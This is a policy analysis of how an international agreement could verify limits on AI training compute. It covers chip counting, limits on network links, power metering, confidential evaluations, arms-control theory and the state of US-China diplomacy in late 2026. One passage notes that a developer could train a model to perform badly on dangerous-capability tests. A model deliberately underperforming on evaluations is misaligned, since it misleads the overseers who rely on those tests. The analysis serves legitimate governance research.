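Inspectors could rule out some large training runs from how the chips are wired together, without seeing any code. In a common form of large-scale training, each group of chips works on different examples, and the groups must then combine their adjustments to the model's weights. A group that answers questions needs to exchange much less data with the outside, because only the questions and answers pass in and out.

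Scher and Thiergart measured the difference using Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it largely in groups of 128 chips, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes for each weight, a group would have to send

405 × 10^9 × 2 ≈ 810 gigabytes

at every step, or about 131 gigabytes a second, and receive as much. The same group answering questions could take in perhaps 40,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Each token needs at most 17 bits, so the traffic would be

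40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes a second.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as answering questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast links inside each group of 128 and limiting the links between groups to 125,000 bytes a second, which leaves enough for questions and answers. They allow for newer training methods that might reduce the traffic 10,000-fold. Training with them would still need 13 million bytes a second, so the limit would make it about 100 times slower, and a 29-day run would take about eight years.

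Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment by eye and leave cameras behind without learning anything about the model. The owner would need a way around the limit on link speed for ordinary work, because loading the Llama model at that speed would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that allows fast transfers at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours, placed where a camera can record its position.

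According to a 2024 estimate, governments could have limits on the links between groups of chips working within two years, using existing technology or minor changes to it. For an agreement that had to start soon, these limits look like the most practical technical check on large training runs. But they would hamper services that handle images and video, which need more traffic than text. They also would not stop a developer from using the separate groups to generate material for later training, and the owner could quickly restore the fast links if its government left the agreement.

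### Meters and recorders

Sensors outside the chips could provide a cross-check. Training and answering questions often produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner could probably disguise one as the other with a modest loss of efficiency, perhaps by making training 20% slower. They suggest that an inspector read the code once, record the power use and network traffic of an approved job, and compare later readings with that record. The inspector would need to see the code again only if the readings changed.

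Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but that re-running and other restrictions could reduce the share that might stay hidden to about 6% of a machine's capacity. For the 100,000 chips in the example, that is 6 × 10^18 FLOP a second, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months. So even a well-monitored site would need other checks if the agreement lasted years.

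Another approach is to record the data that enter and leave a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to do this without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, and inspectors would still have to check them against the owner's declarations. They would provide no evidence about undeclared clusters.

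### Chips that report on their own use

Some chips can already produce a signed statement about their own work. The Confidential Computing feature on NVIDIA's H100 runs an approved program in a protected part of the chip and signs the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most relevant current technology of this kind because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but lists it as needing research and development before governments could use it to enforce rules.

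Baker and colleagues would like chips to issue a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. Inspectors would then have a complete record instead of having to infer the work from power use or traffic. But the chips belong to the party under inspection, which can open, study and attack them for as long as it likes. Security researchers have repeatedly broken similar security features. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own products of this kind and those of its rival AMD. If the AI chips already in use proved too insecure, replacing them would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

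A cheaper option is to put a separate security processor next to the AI chip and seal both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The two sides would need to trust only the small processor and the case. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. When Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the field in July 2026, they still listed the details of controlling declared chips as future work.

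### Checking the results of evaluations

An agreement might also limit what models can do. For example, before releasing a new model widely, developers might have to test whether it could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would then need to know that the developer had tested the right model and reported the result honestly.

A computer can check whether a released model is the same as the one tested by comparing their hashes, short codes that change if even one weight changes. Fine-tuning changes the hash, but the new hash does not show whether the developer made a small correction or a dangerous addition. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers also keep a tamper-proof record of each change.

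During the test, the developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the inspectors want to keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them. Confidential Computing can let a program use both and release only the score. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. The participants were cooperating, which made the pilot much easier than a test between rival governments, each of which would have to assume that the other was trying to break the protection.

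A secure test can still give the wrong result if the developer failed to draw out everything the model can do or deliberately trained it to perform badly. Scher and Thiergart think much more research is needed on how to design such tests. A matching hash proves only that the model on sale is the one that got the score.

### What is ready in late 2026

The next table compares Scher and Thiergart's two-year-old estimates with the state of each method in late 2026. "Available" means that people already use the tools, though not to enforce a treaty. "Prototype" means that somebody has built or tested a version, but rival states could not yet rely on it. "Proposal" means that the method exists mainly on paper.

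| Method | Time needed, as estimated in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sites of 10,000 chips or more | Not estimated | Available, if nobody hides them |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year | Available |
| Registers of chips and workloads | Under 1 year | Available |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | Available |
| Accounting for chip-time | Under 1 year | Proposal |
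| Limiting links between groups of chips | Under 2 years | Proposal, using mostly existing parts |
| Comparing power use with an approved job | Under 2 years | Prototype |
| Re-running a sample on a trusted cluster | 1 to 5 years | Prototype for re-running, proposal for the cluster |
| Confidential evaluations | 1 to 4 years | Prototype |
| Sealed security processors beside chips | 2 to 5 years | Proposal |
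| Full cryptographic proof | Not estimated | Prototype for small models only |

Current methods can show where chips are and what their owners say about them. Methods for checking whether the owners are telling the truth are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart point out that, in the meantime, inspectors could replace some of the missing technology by reading the code themselves. That would work today, but governments would fear espionage.

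### How low to set the limit

The lower the limit on training compute, the more of their chip-time owners have to explain. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements or for ways to check them, and found four that set limits in FLOP. Andrea Miotti and co-authors would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25, and Anthony Aguirre's plan uses the same two figures. Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors would ban runs above 10^25. MIRI's draft is the strictest, with a ban above 10^24. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, found that proposed treaties generally set lower thresholds than existing laws.

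The last column shows how much chip-time the owner of the example's 100,000-chip data centre would have to explain under each limit so that a secret run of the forbidden size would take at least 580 days. The amount differs greatly between limits.

| Ban above | Time using all the chips | Time using an unexplained 5% | Share the owner would have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | 16 years | 50% |
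| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 580 days | 95% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 58 days | 99.5% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 6 days | 99.95% |

Accounting for 95% of the chip-time at a large site would be more than enough to verify a ban on computations above 10^27 FLOP, but almost useless for verifying a ban on those above 10^24 FLOP. No method in development seems likely to account for 99.95% of a large site's work.

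A low limit makes some military AI easier to detect. MIRI's draft would require developers to report any run above 10^22 FLOP, including fine-tuning, so the army's job, at 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP on 64 chips, would come just within the rules. Inspectors would see the marked intelligence reports in the training data, even though the rule does not require developers to report the model's purpose. The other three plans set their general thresholds at 10^25 FLOP or above, far more than this job would use. But an army could avoid the rule in MIRI's draft by using less compute, and the draft would also allow lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites, which might include the army's own.

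Purpose would still matter in some cases under the draft, which would allow exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology, some of them above the 10^24 limit. Inspectors would have to confirm that a run declared as medical really was, though for a specialised model the data would probably be enough to tell.

Negotiators would also have to define an operation. Chips perform more operations a second on shorter numbers, so the same work can produce different totals. The draft converts everything to 16-bit numbers or counts the actual operations, whichever gives the higher figure.

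Because its limit is as low as 10^24 FLOP, the draft could not rely on accounting alone. It limits undeclared groups of chips to 16 so that a secret run would be too slow. According to the draft, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. At declared sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

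## What could still block an agreement on AI verification?

Inspectors who spent every day beside a rival's AI chips could check whether it was keeping to a limit on computing. They would also learn a great deal unrelated to the limit, and a government might refuse them entry for that reason even if it meant to comply.

### Inspectors see too much

Rival states could save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states avoid these agreements because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden weapons also learns something about how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, accounts for little, because a state that wants to prove its compliance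 can let inspectors in.

An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating does not pay, and it must not give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman built a model in which one state might arm secretly and another might monitor it. In simplified form, leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state keeps its promise not to arm if

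(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ G

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, at which point everyone would notice. τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. R is the benefit that the state gets from the deal and would lose if caught, and G is what it expects to gain by cheating. Suppose that the deal saves the two sides a total of 10 units, that G is 5 and that λ is 10%.

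| Chance of detecting an unfinished effort (τ) | Smallest benefit that keeps the first state honest (R) | Left for the monitoring state |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.5 | Nothing, so no deal |
| 60% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 4.5 |

At 60% a deal is possible, but the monitoring state keeps only 2.2 units. If what its inspectors learned improved its prospects in a war by more than that, it would gain more by breaking the deal and using the information. Better monitoring leaves it a larger share, but this helps only if the share grows by more than the military value of what the inspectors learn.

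Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no banned weapons programmes to hide, but its obstruction left other governments unconvinced of that and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, France insisted on the inspections that a broad limit on arms would have required, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which their spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

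Security may not have been the real reason for some of these refusals, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite it. The Iraqi case is harder to explain this way, because Saddam Hussein's secrecy led to his overthrow.

### Twenty-four technologies

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from railcars to cyber weapons, on the two dimensions that Hickey later applied to AI. Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs, and integration determines how much damage the monitoring could do.

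They judged distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how much its military and civilian development differ, how states deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert it from one use to the other. They judged integration by how many tasks the technology performs and how cheaply new users can adopt it. Some technologies changed over time, so they counted 29 cases among the 24 technologies.

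| Military use is | Integration | Prediction | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | The best prospects for agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| Easy to distinguish | High | Agreement possible with few or restricted inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
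| Hard to distinguish | High | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons |

Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, so only inspectors can settle its purpose. States accept inspections because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

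By contrast, the only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

### Rockets before and after 1970

Rockets moved from one group to another, which makes them the most useful case for thinking about AI. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force. The United States therefore asked to inspect both missile and space sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

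By the early 1970s, space launchers and military missiles looked different. The launchers had grown larger to lift heavier loads, and they still burned liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. The military had moved its missiles into underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart, and in the arms talks of that decade the United States stopped demanding inspections. The two governments then agreed to limits.

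Satellites also improved in these years, and the Soviet arsenal caught up with the American one, which made limits more attractive to both countries. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the clearer picture to changes in the rockets, not to better cameras. All three changes probably helped. But Washington dropped its demand for inspections, which is good evidence that the difficulty of telling the rockets apart had been an obstacle and no longer was.

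Early satellites had obvious purposes, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans answered that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way to prove this. The Reagan administration later concluded that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would reveal too much about its satellites.

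Military AI seems to be following the path of space technology, as armed forces turn from small, specialised models to the commercial ones that office workers use.

### How they rated gliders, and what they expect of AI

Vaynman and Volpe rated hypersonic vehicles as hard to distinguish but not widely integrated, which puts them in the same group as nuclear technology, where agreement is difficult but possible. No governments had tried to negotiate limits on gliders, so the case did not test their theory.

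For this rating, Vaynman and Volpe compared gliders with spacecraft, not nuclear warheads with conventional ones. The resemblance between gliders and spacecraft also made a test ban hard to draft. Even a government that could tell every glider from every space plane would not know whether a Dark Eagle carried a nuclear or conventional warhead.

The rating also stops at 2020, when Russia's Avangard was almost the only glider any state claimed to have deployed. Vaynman and Volpe expected that gliders on military launchers would be easier to tell from spacecraft, and by now they probably are, because an army lorry is easy to distinguish from a space centre. They also expected integration to rise as armed forces found more missions for the weapons. If so, states would have less need for inspections to tell gliders from spacecraft, and would find inspections harder to accept.

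Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI in their main ratings, which cover only weapons and the craft that carry them. They did quickly rate some of the technologies they left out, and judged that semiconductors and high-performance computers are both highly integrated and hard to distinguish by military or civilian use. They expect the same of AI, with any sign of military use hidden in the code, and conclude that agreements to control military AI will fail. They think states would do better to agree on behaviour than on capabilities. Others could then watch what a state does with its AI, but they would learn of a violation only after the damage.

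They are pessimistic about rules that apply to military AI. A purpose-neutral limit only requires inspectors to tell a large computation from a small one. In that respect AI looks more like warships than drones, and for weapons in the warship group states managed verification by relying on their own intelligence or restricting where inspectors could go. AI is somewhat harder to verify than warships, though, because nobody can count FLOP from outside a data centre the way a spy can count battleships from the shore. Military and civilian uses would also remain highly integrated under any rule, because one building may hold a company's research, its customers' records and an army's intelligence reports.

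### Better monitors can make the fear worse

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that new technology will let states verify more while revealing less as simply as many proposals assume. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would get only a warning of what the other was doing.

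Even this modest deal would produce revealing data. Suppose that a data centre with 100,000 chips, working at 40% of full speed, reports one number a week, the share of its chip-time that goes to training. If that share rises to 80% for five weeks and then collapses, a rival can calculate that the site has just performed

4 × 10^19 × 0.8 × 3.0 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

and conclude that a large new model is probably finished. Daley adds that a rival could combine such reports with power data, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store them and analyse them years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to guess what future systems might extract from figures it hands over today.

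Daley's main claim is that these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, so its rival is less sure that the state is complying. The rival then asks for more access or builds better tools to analyse the data it has. Either response gives the first state more reason to fear spying, so better monitoring can make agreement harder.

Domestic politics speeds up the cycle, because nobody can calculate how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from seismologists. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. American opponents of a full ban pointed to a real method of cheating, setting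 off the bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock. They assumed it would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents treating every imaginable way to hide a training run as proof that no agreement can work.

He proposes two main remedies. The first, which he calls filterability, is to design the monitoring so that the answer about compliance is separate from all other information, and so that the inspected state can check what the monitors collected and kept. Engineers would have to test how much information leaks over many reports, not just one. The second is to examine doubts before negotiations reach a crisis. A panel that both sides trust would study possible evasions under agreed assumptions and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty, but keep the methods secret so that cheats couldn't use them.

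He also wants scientists from both countries to start testing equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades working on methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles. Monitoring would also have to run during training, with a quick procedure for challenges, because it would be too late to learn of a forbidden model after a rival had finished and copied it.

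The loop is plausible, but Daley gives no example of a better monitor that ruined a deal. Better satellites can only have helped the rocket talks of the 1970s, but they did not need the other side's cooperation, and the loop applies only to data that a state must hand over. Most checks on how chips are used depend on such data. Filterability is also unproven. Daley cites work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture whether the idea would work against a hostile state.

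### A limit that fades

Even if governments solved all this and could verify the compute used in every large training run, that figure might become much less useful, because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

Better algorithms would weaken a compute limit. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year (an assumption for illustration), a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, and a ban on runs above 10^26 would no longer cover it. Negotiators could lower the limit to match, but to rule out a secret run of that smaller size within 580 days, the owner of the 100,000-chip site would have to account for 99.8% of its chip-time, up from 95% under the old limit. Keeping the limit relevant would therefore require more intrusive checks every year, and demands for such checks set off Daley's loop.

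Checks on training can miss new abilities, because reasoning models can solve harder problems without further training if they use more compute on each answer. The accounting methods that Scher and Thiergart describe treat inference, the running of a trained model, as harmless once inspectors know that the links between groups of chips are too slow for training. A data centre could pass that check while running thousands of copies of a model to work on weapon designs.

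Daley still defends monitoring training compute for now. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is ready. He regards training compute as a warning sign, not a measure of capability, and expects negotiators to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Counting chips would stay useful for longer than counting training FLOP, because a state needs chips for both training and inference. But a cap on all chips would restrict the whole economy, and far fewer governments would consider it.

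### Exemptions for military sites

Armed forces would almost certainly ask to exempt their own data centres from any inspections, with good reason. According to Daley, a monitor who checked a declared run could also learn which sites support national-security work, how quickly a state can gather computing power and where its bottlenecks are. That information would be useful for planning an attack. Even MIRI's strict draft treaty makes some allowance for sensitive sites.

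Exempting military chips from inspection would quickly weaken the limit. In the earlier example, the owner of 100,000 chips could account for all but 5% of their time, so a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 580 days. If the same country also had 10,000 exempt military chips running at 40% of full speed, they would add 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second to the unexplained 2 × 10^18, and the run would take about 190 days. With 100,000 exempt chips, it would take less than a month. The exemption would also be hard to define, because armies buy computing from commercial providers. A company with one classified contract might claim the exemption for an entire building.

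Older treaties offer a partial answer. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors count the chips that enter a military site without letting them see what the chips were doing. If everybody then assumed that those chips were used only for forbidden training, negotiators would know the size of the exemption and could bargain over it. This would work only if the military sites were small.

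### Is AI the wrong kind of thing to limit?

Some critics think that the whole effort rests on a mistake. For the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can cover computing time, weights or engineering talent. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.)

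They also expect China to cheat, because courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies did not. They think China would lose less from a pause because it trails in models and chips. They want the United States to rely on what it and its allies control, such as chip-making machines, chip designs and skilled workers, and to deny these to China for as long as the advantage lasts, which they estimate at five to ten years.

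Dodge and Hochberg are right that no inspector could track every use of a general model, from legal briefs to emails. But under a purpose-neutral limit, inspectors would count chips and chip-time instead. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on tracking chips, because a government cannot keep them from China without knowing where they are. They cite smuggling through Singapore and Chinese customers renting restricted chips through the cloud as signs of how poorly the present controls work. These problems would affect a treaty too, but a treaty would at least give both governments a reason to help find the chips.

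Their point about who gains is stronger. Daley accepts that a country that expects a decisive and lasting lead has little reason to warn its rival. The agreement he proposes makes sense only if both sides doubt that a lead would last. If American leaders expect their lead to last, they won't agree to it, however good the sensors are.

Politics also seems to have shaped past verification about as much as technology did. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the strength of verification in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on the most dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. New START scored 57 and the Biological Weapons Convention only 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to political conditions, such as two equal powers that could both insist on checks. They chose the weights themselves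 and did the work at a two-day event, so the exact scores mean little, but the exceptions are too large to depend on the weights. For AI, they think reporting duties are the most feasible and deep access to systems and training data is much less feasible.

Political conditions can also change quickly. Vaynman argues in a new book that leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

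### Where diplomacy stands

The main initiatives of late 2026 give no state a right to check another's computing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), which President Trump signed with AI companies on 29 September, is voluntary and domestic. Six companies have promised to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global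 framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Talks between Washington and Beijing matter more for verification, because the two governments would have to inspect each other. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the dialogue did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

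In September the United States and China promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the subject super intelligence and the Chinese one calls it AI. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

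An alert channel needs no inspectors, so it avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. It resembles the launch notices that Washington and Moscow kept exchanging after most of their other arrangements collapsed. Sharing test methods could become something like the joint technical work that Daley wants, if the scientists are allowed to compare real equipment.

Neither president has asked for more. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported both positions. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that new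 American restrictions on AI chips were straining relations. With those restrictions, Washington was already pursuing part of the policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer.

The one new promise about military AI came a day later, when Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. In September, Kimball had complained in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that even for nuclear launches, governments had no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account. Human involvement could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or approves a list of targets in seconds. An outsider could tell which had happened only from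 the targeting system's records, which no army would willingly show a rival.

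## Which proposals for glide weapons carry over to AI?

Launch notices are not the only glide-weapon measure with an AI equivalent. The others have one too, and some of these equivalents are much closer than others. (In the table, a cluster is a group of linked chips that can work on one job.)

| Measure for glide weapons | Nearest AI form | What observers would check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
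| Ban intercontinental missiles that could carry either warhead | Keep general-purpose models out of the armed forces | Software on classified networks | Fails |
| Declare what each type carries | Declare each cluster and each model military or civilian | Chips at the declared sites | Carries over in part: clusters, but not models |
| Base nuclear and conventional weapons apart | Give the armed forces their own data centres | Buildings, and the chips that enter them | Carries over in part |
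| Give notice of launches | Give notice of large training runs | Use of chips at declared sites during the run | Carries over in part |
| Ban flight tests | Pause training runs above a threshold | Use of chips at every large site | Carries over in part |
| Control exports | Restrict sales of chips and rented computing | Shipments and cloud customers | Carries over in part: chips, but not models |
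| Count every long-range missile, whatever it carries | Limit chips or training compute, whatever the purpose | Number of chips and how their owners use the time | Carries over |
| Trade limits on gliders for limits on missile defences | Trade monitoring for access to chips | Deliveries of chips, and the monitoring data | Carries over in part |
| Check warheads with a neutron detector | Inspect weights, training data or logs | Whatever files the owner presents | Fails, except for specialised models |

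Most of the proposals that carry over only in part do so for the same reason. Inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles, because a chip can be in only one place, but a model is a file that its owner can copy while the original stays where it was.

### Two ways round an agreement

Two imaginary states illustrate the differences. Country A signs an agreement and opens its large data centres to inspectors. One of its companies declares a civilian model. The army secretly copies the model and fine-tunes the copy to help choose targets, using the same small amount of compute as in the earlier example (64 chips for three days, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP).

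Country B signs the same agreement but keeps a military cluster of 10,000 chips outside it. Other governments can see the building in satellite images but know nothing about the work inside. At 40% of full speed, the cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. It could also do Country A's entire fine-tuning job in 71 minutes, so a government with such a cluster would have no reason to misuse a declared site.

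### Declared chips and declared models

Acton wanted governments to declare whether each type of missile is nuclear, conventional or dual-capable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons, already runs a detailed system of declarations. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools.

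One of the tools is the physical inventory listing, in which a nuclear plant itemises all the nuclear material it holds. The agency compares the list with earlier reports and its own measurements to see whether any material is missing. For AI, the company running a data centre would submit a confidential list of its chips, servers, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates the feasibility of this idea as low, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. That seems too pessimistic for an agreement between two governments, since the United States and Russia exchanged lists of missiles and bombers for years without any agency between them.

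The same method would not work for models. An enrichment plant's books no longer balance after it sends 20 kilograms of uranium to a weapons laboratory, but a company that sends a model to the army still has the model, so its inventory does not change. Country A's declaration would therefore remain accurate in every detail that an inspector could check.

If inspectors registered every chip at the factory, they might detect Country B's cluster by noticing that 10,000 chips had never reached a declared site. At present, researchers cannot trace the owners of so many other chips that they would not notice these 10,000.

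Labelling a cluster "civilian" would be a promise that nobody does military work there. Armed forces rent computing from commercial providers, so an honest government might have to label many of its largest sites as both civilian and military. A rival would learn little from that label, just as it cannot tell which warhead a DF-26 missile carries from the statement that it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional one.

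### Separate military data centres

A government could move all its military AI work into data centres that only the armed forces use, so that data centres labelled civilian did only civilian work. Inspections of the civilian sites would then be much easier to accept, because a monitor who checked a company's training run would see only commercial secrets.

China has a strong reason to hide which of its mobile missiles are nuclear, because an enemy that knew could hunt them. Secrecy protects a large data centre less, since it cannot move and satellites will probably find it anyway. Separation would still tell an enemy which of the known buildings to attack. Iran, for example, would have wanted to destroy the computers behind Maven. An army could reduce this danger by spreading its chips over many small sites, because groups of chips that only run trained models need little connection to one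 another. But a site with 1,000 chips has cooling like a hospital's, so other governments would lose the visibility that made separation useful.

A rival would also learn how much computing the army owned, though this might reveal less than generals fear. Scher and Thiergart's example had a group of 128 chips taking in perhaps 40,000 tokens a second while it answered questions. Country B's 10,000 chips make 78 such groups, which could take in

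78 × 40,000 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 tokens a day.

That is enough for 27 million intelligence reports of 10,000 tokens each, probably far more than any army has to read. The size of the site would therefore be weak evidence of how commanders were using it.

Putting civilian and military models in separate buildings would not keep them apart. An army that stores its nuclear warheads at another base has to bring them back by road, but it can copy a company's model over a network in minutes. The Pentagon relies on such transfers, for example in Maven. Country A could move its fine-tuning to a declared military site, where it would be legal.

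For Country B, separation would at least show how much computing the agreement left out. Suppose that the limit is 10^26 FLOP, that a secret run should take at least 580 days, and that inspectors can account for all the chips elsewhere. The largest cluster that negotiators could safely ignore is then

10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^7 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip) = 5,000 chips.

Country B has twice that. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the safe number would fall to 500, which a serious military programme would be unlikely to accept.

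### Notice of training runs

Notice of a launch helps the other side avoid mistaking what its satellites will detect anyway for an attack, an error that could be fatal within minutes. No government would mistake the start of a training run for an attack. Notice of a run would instead help prevent surprise at what a rival can do several months later. Daley calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap, but thinks it would still be worth having because it would spare each side an emergency effort to catch up.

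The difference matters most when a state gives no notice. Infrared sensors detect an unannounced rocket launch almost at once, but an unannounced training run may go undetected until somebody uses the model. Country B could train a model for 290 days without giving notice, and other governments would see only a building using electricity as usual.

Country A would not have to notify anyone, because its fine-tuning is about 6,000 times smaller than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Negotiators could lower the threshold to 10^22 FLOP to include it, but a site with 100,000 chips can do that much computing in 250 seconds. If the site spent a fifth of its time on jobs just above the new threshold, its owner would have to announce about 70 of them a day. The army could also describe its own job as something else.

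The United States and China could begin without a new institution. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials could send training notices through the channel they use for AI incidents. Advance notices would add to incident reports, which come after something has gone wrong, and would require no inspectors at first. Like the missile notices, they would mostly cover runs that nobody was trying to hide.

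### A pause

The AI measure closest to a ban on flight tests is a pause on training runs above a threshold. The pause would cover medical and military models alike, so a developer could not avoid it by calling a run civilian, the way a state could avoid a flight-test ban by presenting a glide-weapon test as a space-plane test.

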